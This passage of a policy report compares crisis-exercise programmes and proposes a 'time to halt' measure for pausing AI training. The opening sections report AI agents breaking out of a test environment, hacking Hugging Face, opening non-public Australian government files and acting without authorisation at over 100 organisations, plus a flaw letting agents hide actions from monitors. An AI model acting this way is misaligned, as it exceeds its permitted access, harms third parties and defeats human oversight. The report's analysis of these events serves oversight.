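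By 31 August both kinds of evaluation were running again. Outside testers had to agree to new practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the test environment was sealed. Most RL had resumed too, with a new automatic monitor in the higher-risk environments. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready.

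On 14 August, probably while some of these environments were still paused, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two positions are compatible, because a company can keep training a model while withholding some of its training tasks. But the word "pause" conveys little unless a company lists what it has stopped.

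Anthropic's best-documented restart conditions come from an earlier episode. In April, after finding that it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month but did not stop training. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they had been fixed and recertified. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training, much as OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the alert of 27 June.

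### Who decided and who checked

Neither company has named the person who ordered a pause. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was regularly briefing this committee. But after the attack, the company planned to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it, so these powers were probably unclear when staff needed them.

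Outside checks covered only part of the record. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis of the July attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the evaluation run, the shutdown that began on 19 July and all the later training pauses.

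In October the same two groups reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Anthropic was planning a METR review of its own incidents. No outsider appears to have confirmed that any of the paused training had stopped, though evaluators working inside the companies might have been able to.

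The next table divides each pause into four intervals. "Not published" means that the companies' accounts discussed here do not give the figure.

| Pause | Event to detection | Detection to decision | Decision to actual stop | Stop to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluation, July | 8 days from the first break-in | Less than 5 hours 34 minutes | Complete by the next day | No restart reported |
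| OpenAI's RL, summer | The same 8 days | Not published | Not published | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same 8 days | Not published | Unclear whether it was running | Ended 28 August; start not published |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Within 15 minutes | Not published | Not published | 11 days |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations | Not published | Not published | Not published | At most 39 days, if it began on 23 July |
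| Anthropic's higher-risk RL | Not published | Not published | Not published | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

The time from decision to stop is missing for every training pause. Outsiders cannot work it out because they would need the time of the order and the computers' activity logs. This may be the most useful of the four figures for a halt, and the companies could publish it without revealing much about their models.

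### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Without the exact day in August, we know only that OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

Faster notification could have shortened only the second part of the delay. Even if OpenAI had told the Australian government as soon as it knew, the government would have heard at least six weeks late. An exercise that begins when a company reports an incident would miss the first and longer part.

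The second part still matters, because a government that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and check what else the intruder saw. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic had only three organisations to contact. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed its incidents.

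AI developers have no international contact list like those used for nuclear and health emergencies. A late or misdirected warning could do more damage between rival countries than it did with Australia, an American ally, because a rival government that discovered the intrusion first might reasonably take it for espionage.

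## What exercises find, what they miss, and why programmes decay

The table compares each exercise programme described so far with the closest real event.

| Programme | What participants practised | What they found | What a real event showed | Was the fault fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil-sharing tests, 1976 to 1985 | Redistributing oil on paper | American companies expected a burden-sharing scheme that did not exist | Members never activated the system, even when prices soared in 1979 | Not by 1985; members later turned to stock releases |
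| IEA response exercises since 2002 | Consulting, reporting data and agreeing on a release | Evaluations are confidential | In 2026 members agreed within a day but needed almost a year to deliver | Partly; members sped up releases in October 2026 |
| Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 | Managing an accident from a centre near the plant | Little about a simultaneous earthquake, which local planners had assumed would not happen | The centre lost power and telephones on the first afternoon | Japan replaced its regulator and emergency guide afterwards |
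| IAEA full-scale exercises, 2005 and 2013 | Exchanging messages and offering help | The agency published some urgent messages slowly | The first formal message naming Fukushima Daiichi took three hours | Partly; there are no public results from 2025 |
| WHO's Crystal and JADE | Answering an emailed alert and notifying WHO | Dead telephone numbers and missing risk assessments | In 2020 China took two days to answer WHO, not one | Telephone contact was little better in 2024 than in 2008 |
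| WHO's Polaris exercises, 2025 and 2026 | Sharing staff and data in a declared emergency | Late public warnings and incompatible data systems | No pandemic since | Unknown; there is no public after-action report |
| AI crisis simulations, 2025 and 2026 | Advising a president or cabinet | Participants doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown | OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last known copy of one model | OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing; no international mechanism exists |
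| OpenAI's break-out test, 2026 | Having AI agents try to escape its research systems | Unknown flaws and some routes to the internet | A model had already reached the internet that September | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |

### Slow messages and unclear authority

Messages were slow in both nuclear safety and health, only partly because of technology. Often someone in the affected country already had the information, but officials took time to translate it, seek approval or decide whether to tell anyone. Oil ministries had an easier task in March 2026 because the loss of supply was public and no government had to admit to anything.

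Authority was unclear in all three fields. Many of WHO's contact points could not get information from other ministries. In Tokyo, two groups tried to direct the Fukushima response at once. During the fourth oil-sharing test, three American offices never settled their dispute over the country's obligations. A drill that ends when the contact point replies would miss these problems, which arise when that official tries to get someone else to act.

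### Which faults practice can cure

Exercises help most with outdated contacts and unfamiliar forms. An official who has filled in the IAEA's accident form several times will probably do it faster in a real emergency, and a test call will show that a number no longer works. But someone still has to replace the number, which may be why years of Crystal exercises have improved telephone contact so little.

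No amount of practice would fix other faults, such as Europol's lack of an agreement to share intelligence with Morocco, or the IAEA's lack of a mandate to forecast the Fukushima accident. An exercise can reveal them, but fixing them takes a new law, a new mandate or a political bargain.

Governments mostly made those bargains after disasters. IAEA members gave the agency its forecasting role after Fukushima, and states agreed to set up National IHR Authorities after COVID-19. The main exception is the fourth oil-sharing test, which led to changes in IEA and American policy within about eight months, probably partly because it had embarrassed the American government in front of its allies.

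A fault that participants notice in an exercise can still recur decades later. GAO reported that in the fifth oil-sharing test, in 1985, some companies offered oil that the intended recipient could not use because of its characteristics. In 2026, most of the oil that IEA members pledged was crude, while many buyers needed diesel. The two problems are not identical, but in both cases the number of barrels was a poor measure of how much oil the recipients could use.

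### What researchers have measured

Researchers have studied health exercises in some detail, but there is little evidence that the exercises improve performance in real emergencies. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, explain that health agencies rely on exercises because large emergencies are too rare to supply much data. They describe past evaluation as inconsistent and found little research on what conclusions a simulated emergency can support. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* similarly concludes that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing an exercise work, although some studies have found video and photography efficient.

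A rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, covers 15 articles. Ten describe and evaluate a single exercise, three deal with several exercises, and two are about evaluation itself. Judging by that description, none tests whether organisations that had exercised did better in a real emergency than those that had not. One of the articles on evaluation reviews 64 further studies, so researchers have evaluated many exercises but have seldom studied how the participants performed in a later crisis.

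The outcome measures are mostly what participants said and what observers saw. A 2019 study, one of the more careful in the rapid review, evaluated an online tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the exercise, and again one and six months later. They also used independent evaluators' observations and notes from the debriefing. Six months is a long follow-up for this field, but the later surveys recorded only participants' self-reports.

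Researchers who study exercises often belong to the organisation that runs them. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) analysed the outputs of WHO's exercises and reviews from 2016 to 2019. The researchers worked in the WHO departments responsible for country exercises and health security preparedness. This gave them access and experience that outsiders lack, but also an interest in the programme's reputation.

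A randomised trial would give better evidence. An organiser could draw lots to decide which national offices train first, then send every office the same unannounced alert before the rest are trained. Suppose that 80% of trained offices answer in time, against 60% of the others. With 20 offices in each group, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, too wide to distinguish that 20-point difference from chance. With about 98 in each group, which the 197 parties to the International Health Regulations could supply, the margin would fall to about 12 points. A convincing trial of one alert would therefore need more offices than a single WHO region has, but the full set of parties would be enough.

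Without such trials, the best evidence on whether exercises lead to improvement comes from following one exercise's findings through to the next emergency. Britain has published enough to do this for Exercise Cygnus.

### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, traced what happened to the findings from Cygnus, an exercise held over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part in the exercise, which included four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis centre. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, which would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

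The participants' main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They recorded 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and social care were short of extra staff and capacity. They had also relied on what colleagues remembered from the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of opening the plans. That may work for a few years, but an organisation loses that knowledge when those colleagues leave.

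The response began quickly. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza with a committee of ministers. They did not mention the exercise's main conclusion, but agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan in April, but left out all three ideas.

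The work then slowed. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources. The board's deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The ministers' committee never met again. By June 2020, months into the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing excess deaths, but not the plans for extra capacity in health and social care.

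Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The exercise and the board may have made him less worried than if there had been neither.

Completing all 22 lessons would not have been enough. Cygnus started in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Nobody in Britain had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown before 2020. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus.

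A smaller exercise had come closer to what Britain would need. In February 2016 officials in Exercise Alice discussed an imagined outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people in its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but not the briefing paper or the quarantine planning.

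According to Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията* (2026), the inquiry found in its report of 19 November 2026 that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but that Britain went months without a system for mass testing, tracing or isolation. Hallett thinks Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had acted on past exercises and rehearsed more widely. That is plausible, but the Alice scenario had only 50 cases, and a plan for an outbreak of that size might still have failed in March 2020.

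The lessons were not new either. In June 2003, after Britain's first case of SARS, participants in Exercise Shipshape had already raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, extra hospital capacity and care homes. Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy described the same pattern among American emergency services in *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006). Reviews of one disaster after another reported poor communication, uncoordinated leadership and weak planning, and agencies were much better at identifying these lessons than at changing what they did.

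### How an exercise becomes a ritual

An exercise programme becomes ritualized when it continues but no longer tests what could fail. Hallett thought British exercises had come close to this, because their reports had become "an end in themselves". Ordinary incentives can lead to this without anyone intending it.

A government that embarrasses itself in a hard exercise has a reason to ask for an easier one, as the United States did after the fourth oil-sharing test. Its officials can usually justify the request, for example by arguing that a simpler exercise is better for training new staff, and others find it hard to object because the argument may be true.

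Self-assessment makes this easier, because organisers who grade their own exercise can describe a fault as a useful learning point and move on. Secrecy also hides faults from the people most likely to complain about them. Britain's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

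Lessons also get lost when they have no owner or deadline. The Alice actions are the clearest example, but even a lesson with an owner on paper may not be acted on. An official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches the 22 Cygnus lessons to work in progress, including "business-as-usual" activities of the organisations involved. That may be accurate, but it lets an organisation answer a finding by pointing to something it was already doing, so a reader cannot tell whether anything changed.

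Money and staff move to other work in quiet years. The six-year gap between IEA exercises shows how easily even a regular programme can lapse. Fixing the problems that exercises find is even easier to postpone, because it has no scheduled date and involves no foreign visitors. In Northern Ireland, officials working on pandemic plans moved to Brexit preparations in 2019 and did not return to the plans before COVID-19 arrived. An internal email in November 2019 described the state of the region's civil emergency branch as "dire".

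These pressures reinforce one another. An exercise takes a few days, has a visible end and produces a report, while fixing the problems it finds can take years and often falls to a department that did not attend. If ministers ask only whether officials have held an exercise, officials will put holding exercises ahead of fixing the problems.

The sociologist Lee Clarke offered a more sceptical explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and surviving a nuclear war. Organisations had little or no successful experience of these tasks, so they could not base their plans on what had worked. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they served mainly to persuade the public and regulators that someone was in control. On this view an exercise can support the fantasy, because participants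 rehearse the feasible parts of a plan, such as telephoning one another, and spectators conclude that the whole plan works.

Clarke's argument only partly fits Britain. South Korea showed that mass testing and quarantine were possible, so Britain's failure was mostly neglect. The argument fits a coordinated AI halt better. Nobody has yet verified that rival states have stopped training, so a well-run rehearsal of the telephone calls could create confidence in a halt that no one knows how to check. This is an inference from Clarke's cases, none of which involved AI.

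### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Britain's next large pandemic exercise followed a recommendation from Hallett's inquiry. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered in turn the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease, according to a parliamentary record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants practised the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), about 6,000 professionals joined each phase, roughly six times as many as in Cygnus. The organisers also consulted 2,000 members of the public.

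It was a much better test, but critics in the House of Lords found two weaknesses. Baroness Finn pointed out that a real pandemic is relentless, whereas participants in Pegasus had weeks to rest between exercise days, so the exercise could not show how well officials make decisions when tired. Lord Scriven said that local resilience forums were now clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The minister, Baroness Anderson, mentioned £460 million for health and a pilot scheme for local forums, but did not promise the multi-year funding Lord Scriven asked for. If trained staff leave because there is no money to keep them, the next exercise will have to teach the same roles to their replacements.

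The scenario also covered only one disease, although ministers expected the lessons to apply to others, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) described Britain's resilience plans as largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. An exercise that combined a pandemic with a cyberattack on hospitals would test the response to simultaneous emergencies, which Pegasus apparently did not test.

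The main failure of Cygnus was in the follow-up, and it is too early to judge Pegasus on that. Dalton told Parliament in *Disease Control* (2025) that live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* had asked governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise, and a separate action plan. The government promised its full report for the winter of 2026, more than a year after the live phases, and the report does not appear to have been published by late November. Ministers could defend the delay on the grounds that a fourth phase, on recovery, was still to come in 2026, but accepting that defence would let organisers postpone any awkward report by adding another phase.

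Some findings have reached policy sooner. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early results from Pegasus. The government says the strategy is not a pandemic response plan and does not set out operational roles, so the public cannot yet check whether the exercise has changed who would do what. Ministers have promised one major national exercise a year with published findings, so any delay will be easy to see.

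### Acquaintance and trust

Defenders of routine exercises can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that even an exercise that reveals nothing new brings together people who will need one another in a crisis. When Baroness Finn complained that Pegasus was unrealistic, Baroness Anderson answered that it was partly meant to make sure people knew each other, which she said had not always been true during COVID-19.

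There is some evidence that exercises improve the response to real emergencies. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, notes that countries which had exercised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. It also cites research linking regular participation with better responses overall. Participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying important gaps, which suggests that they valued other benefits more.

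But the countries were judging their own performance, and those that chose to exercise together may already have had good relations. A better test would compare neighbouring countries that cooperated equally well beforehand, only some of which then exercised together. Liaison officers may also build relationships more directly than exercises do, as the IAEA's officers seem to have done in Tokyo in 2011 while working on a real accident.

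Relationships formed at exercises also fade faster than people might expect, because they are lost when either person leaves. If one in five officials leaves each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, and departures are independent, two people who meet at an exercise have a 41% chance of both being in post two years later. After three years, the longest gap Hallett recommended between national pandemic exercises, the chance is about 26%. If relationships are the main benefit, short meetings every few months would probably build more of them than a large exercise every three years.

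## Measuring readiness by time

To tell whether exercises improve anything, organisers need a figure they can compare from year to year and with real emergencies. Response time is an obvious candidate. The IAEA already records it in full-scale exercises, and the existing regimes set some time limits, though it is often unclear when those limits start to run.

### Deadlines in the existing rules

Under Annex 1 of the IHR, national authorities must "assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours", as PAHO (2023) summarises it. If the event might be an international emergency, they must then notify WHO "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information", according to the amended text published by the Council of the EU. The 24 hours start when the assessment ends, so a government can take three days to notify WHO after hearing of an outbreak without breaking either rule. Neither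 limit covers the time before anyone reports the outbreak to the national authorities.

A government that significantly restricts international traffic for health reasons also has to inform WHO within 48 hours of the restriction taking effect, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026). WHO may therefore not learn of a closed border until two days after it closes.

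The nuclear notification convention sets no deadline in hours. It requires a state where an accident happens to "forthwith notify" the countries the accident may affect (United Nations, 1986). A government cannot treat "forthwith" as permission to wait 23 hours, but it is also hard to prove that a government was late. For example, the word does not establish whether Japan's three-hour delay over Fukushima Daiichi was too long.

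The IEA has the loosest rule. It expects consultation "within a couple of days" and sets no deadline for the oil to arrive.

### The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks

In 2021 staff of Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation based in New York, proposed a more complete standard called 7-1-7. Under it, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of it emerging, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete its first response within seven days of notification. The first response consists of seven actions: investigating, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely, protecting the affected community, informing the public and setting up coordination.

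The first interval starts at emergence, a date investigators work out afterwards. For a disease that is new to an area, this is the day the first linked patient fell ill. A country that notices an outbreak late therefore cannot appear fast just by reporting it promptly once it knows.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 real events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials reconstructed the dates from records and checked them at workshops. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covers Liberia, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand, both from January 2024 to June 2025.

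| Study | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response completed in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435, of which 827 had complete dates | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

In the five-country study, the median times were six days to detect, less than one day to notify and eight days to respond. Although these medians were close to the target, almost three-quarters of the events missed at least one part of it, and one outbreak went undetected for 157 days. Responders had started at least one action within a day of notification in 80% of events but completed all the actions within a week in only 49%, so measuring only the time to the first action would have made the results look much better.

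The causes of delay differed by stage. Detection problems arose mostly in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because whoever noticed the event did not tell the right authority. Responders waited for money, laboratory results and supplies. Some of these delays can be reduced. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian fund for early investigations that cut the median response time from six days to two. Later studies in Cambodia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia also found that patients often delayed seeking care, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

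These percentages are less reliable than they appear. In the five-country study, governments chose the events and assessed their own timing, and several of the researchers worked for Resolve to Save Lives. Liberia's better results since then don't prove that the country has improved, because 61% of the newer events were mpox outbreaks. The Thai figure of 50% excludes events with missing dates. If all of those events had failed to meet the target, the figure would be 29%.

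*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 African outbreaks from 2024 using different limits. Only 40% met a detection limit of under three days, measured until the first patient arrived at a clinic. The median notification took less than a day, but notification of one meningitis outbreak took 103 days.

*An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found that, across 81 outbreaks in Uganda, frequent experience of similar outbreaks was one of the two best predictors of speed. This is mildly encouraging for exercises, although a real outbreak may teach people far more than a simulated one.

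### Defining time to halt

The 7-1-7 target has no separate interval for deciding to act. In cholera outbreaks, this decision can cause much of the delay. People interviewed for *Optimizing the implementation of case-area targeted interventions during cholera outbreaks* said responses in Nigeria and Mozambique were late because declaring an outbreak was politically difficult. Elsewhere, teams were unsure whether to act on one confirmed case or wait for a declaration. A coordinated AI halt would need agreement between rival governments, so exercises should time the decision separately.

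Time to halt can be defined as a sum of seven intervals:

Time to halt = detection + notification + assessment + decision + transmission + technical stop + verification

Each clock starts when the previous one stops, so any delay between two stages is counted. If several governments or sites must complete a stage, it ends when the last of them finishes. Nobody has used this measure, so the proofs of completion in the table are proposals, and the hours are invented.

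| Stage | Clock starts | Proof of completion | Invented hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First warning sign in any log, established afterwards | A time-stamped alert that a named person has opened | 48 |
| Notification | Someone opens the alert | A signed acknowledgement from every contact point | 3 |
| Assessment | Last acknowledgement | A written finding on whether the event meets the trigger | 18 |
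| Decision | Finding issued | A recorded decision by every party, listing the covered runs | 30 |
| Transmission | Last party decides | Every site operator reads back an authenticated order | 2 |
| Technical stop | Last read-back | Logs and power readings showing that each covered run has stopped | 3 |
| Verification | Last run stops | Inspectors' signed confirmation for every site, including a search for runs moved elsewhere | 136 |
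| Total | | | 240 |

The first starting point is the easiest to get wrong. Uganda met the whole 7-1-7 target in its 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a relative of Ebola, taking six days to detect, less than one to notify and two to respond. But in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) counted from when the first known case crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, not from when the first linked patient fell ill there. That starting point fairly tests Uganda's own health system, but it is a weaker measure of how quickly the two countries together noticed the virus. For an international halt, the clock should start at the first sign in any participating country.

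### Which stage dominates

In the invented example, verification takes 57% of the ten days. Notification and transmission, which a telephone drill would practise, together take five hours, or about 2%. Halving both would shorten the halt by two and a half hours, while cutting verification by a quarter would shorten it by 34 hours.

The answer is different if the main concern is the danger from the training itself. The last run stops after 104 hours, and detection accounts for 46% of that time. During the remaining 136 hours, every developer has stopped, but no government can be sure that its rivals have. Organisers should therefore report both the time until the last run stops and the time until the halt is verified.

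Detection can also take as long as the other six stages combined. OpenAI's detection times in 2026 ranged from under 15 minutes to eight days. If the other stages stay as in the table, the total time to halt is about 192 hours with detection in 15 minutes and 384 hours with detection in eight days.

### Why averages and a few good drills mislead

Suppose that ten data centres must stop by a deadline and that each has a 95% chance of doing so. If the sites succeed or fail independently, the probability that all ten meet the deadline is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. An official could truthfully report that each site was 95% reliable, yet the halt as a whole would miss its deadline about four times in ten. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each site would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

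Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic here. In the five-country outbreak study, about 19% of events would have met all three parts of the target if success on each part had been independent, but 27% did. Data centres with the same operator or software may also succeed or fail together. If so, the probability that all ten stop in time is between 60% and 95%, and a single shared fault could delay them all.

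Average times are also a poor measure of readiness. If nine sites take two hours each to stop and the tenth takes ten days, the median is two hours and the mean is about 26 hours. The halt is not complete until the tenth site stops, so exercise reports should publish the slowest time.

A short record of successful drills is also weak evidence of reliability. A system with a true failure rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten clean drills therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean drills, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

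An organiser would need a little over a year to collect 59 results from weekly drills, but would need until the 2080s with one full-scale exercise a year. Frequent drills can therefore give good evidence about stages that are cheap to rehearse, such as notification, while confidence in verification will have to come mostly from inspecting its parts. The calculation also assumes that drills resemble real emergencies, so successes in drills announced beforehand are weaker evidence.

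### How short the deadline should be

The right deadline depends on how much harm each extra day allows, which modelling can roughly estimate for outbreaks. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* cites estimates that starting emergency vaccination after 15 days, instead of the current, longer averages, would reduce cholera cases by about 80% but meningitis cases by only about 35%. Watakulsin and colleagues explain that Thai law gives health workers three hours to report 13 especially dangerous diseases and seven days to report 57 others.

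At the rated speed used in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10^20 operations a second and reach the treaty's prohibition threshold for AI training in under three hours. In the 104 hours before the hypothetical halt took effect, it could perform 37 times that much computation. Real clusters run more slowly, but even at 40% of rated speed this one would need only about seven hours to reach the threshold. An emergency halt would therefore be far too slow to enforce such a limit, so governments would have to approve large training runs before they began.

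But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose the harm a system could do doubles every 100 days as training continues. A delay of 104 hours increases it by about 3%, which might be tolerable. If it doubles every day, the same delay increases it about twentyfold. Both rates are invented, and nobody can say with confidence which would be closer to the truth for a particular dangerous capability. A cautious government would plan for a fast case and check whether its procedures were fast enough.

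A coordinated halt might not finish in time to prevent a break-in by AI agents. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, its new monitoring gave more than 30 hours' warning of the break-in. In the invented example, 56 hours pass between detection and the last run stopping, so the agents would have broken in well before the halt was complete.

Governments could set two deadlines. The operator of the affected site would have to stop it provisionally within minutes or hours, and governments would then have a few days to decide whether everyone else must stop too. They could also choose an earlier trigger, which would give them more time but also cause more false alarms.

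### Gaming, false alarms and wrong decisions

A short deadline may cause false alarms, because it encourages people to report before they have checked. How much false alarms matter depends on the response a report triggers. By July 2026, Uganda had tested more than 2,337 people for viral haemorrhagic fevers and confirmed 20 Bundibugyo cases, which is more than a hundred people tested for each case. That was acceptable because a missed infection does much more harm than an unnecessary test.

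An international halt would be very expensive, so a first report should lead only to an assessment. The deadline for reporting a suspicion can then be very short, and the deadline for assessing it somewhat longer. Organisers could also publish the number of false alarms alongside response times, so that nobody can improve one by worsening the other unnoticed.

Participants can also appear to meet a target by choosing a convenient starting point or leaving out awkward cases, perhaps without intending to. Kayiwa and colleagues acknowledge that people at Uganda's review may have given the answers they thought others wanted to hear. The best protection is probably to have outsiders set the starting time from computer logs after the exercise, and to count a missing record as a missed deadline.

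The logs need checking too. Malaria programme staff interviewed for *Evaluating Thailand’s malaria reactive surveillance and response strategies for malaria elimination* complained that a weekly cut-off in the database marked some work as late when it had been done on time.

More than 30 countries voluntarily contribute data to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard*, which shows no country's results without its permission. A government therefore has little to gain from falsifying its data, but outsiders cannot see which countries are slow. States taking part in a halt would need to know which site had missed its deadline, even if they kept that from the public.

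The objection that speed does not show whether a decision was right is harder to answer, because a stage can become faster without making anyone safer. Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response and the magnitude, severity* (2025) summarises a study of 84 Ugandan outbreaks, in which slower detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. The time to the first response was not significantly associated with any of these. Slower notification was associated with fewer cases, probably because officials report severe outbreaks sooner.

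A missed deadline can also be harmless. Thai officials reported 19 suspected cases of MERS later than the one-day target, and all 19 tested negative.

Exercise organisers can partly address this by including scenarios that do not call for a halt. A panel that does not know how long the participants took could then judge each decision on the information available at the time. If a group always decides within six hours but orders a halt in every scenario, its speed does not show that it can tell a real emergency from a false one.

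## Designing an international exercise programme for an AI halt

Anyone who wanted to rehearse an AI halt would have few examples to follow. Several recent proposals for handling an AI crisis recommend exercises, but each covers them in only a few sentences, and none includes criteria for passing.

### What existing proposals offer

The broadest proposal comes from the British think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that governments may agree on strong international AI rules only after a crisis, so they should prepare draft agreements and emergency powers in advance. These powers would take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. They also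 want shutdown switches built into AI systems and formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises mainly so that decision-makers can practise explaining a crisis to the public and working with other countries. They do not connect the exercises to the switches or the triggers, although relying on an untested switch would be unwise.

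*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority keep a library of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and with what resources. Reviewers would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only some scenarios, organisations willing to file, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. The plans would be a good starting point for a halt exercise, because participants could compare their actions with what they had promised. A tabletop would not show whether they could carry out their plans, and Mengesha warns that some organisations may file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to follow.

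China already has an emergency framework with four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists tabletop exercises under recovery, as a way to help people remember past incidents and near misses. OpenAI's July incident would suit such an exercise well because its timeline is public. But an organisation that exercises only after an incident has had no practice for the first one. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in limiting the damage.

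The 2024 paper *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) comes closest to proposing a real drill. It recommends regular drills to test the technical and organisational systems for passing on a warning and acting on it. It also recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside AI companies and a clearer division of work between agencies, all of which a drill could test. But the paper focuses on the US federal government, and its international recommendations cover dialogue, agreed red lines and fast communication, but not joint drills.

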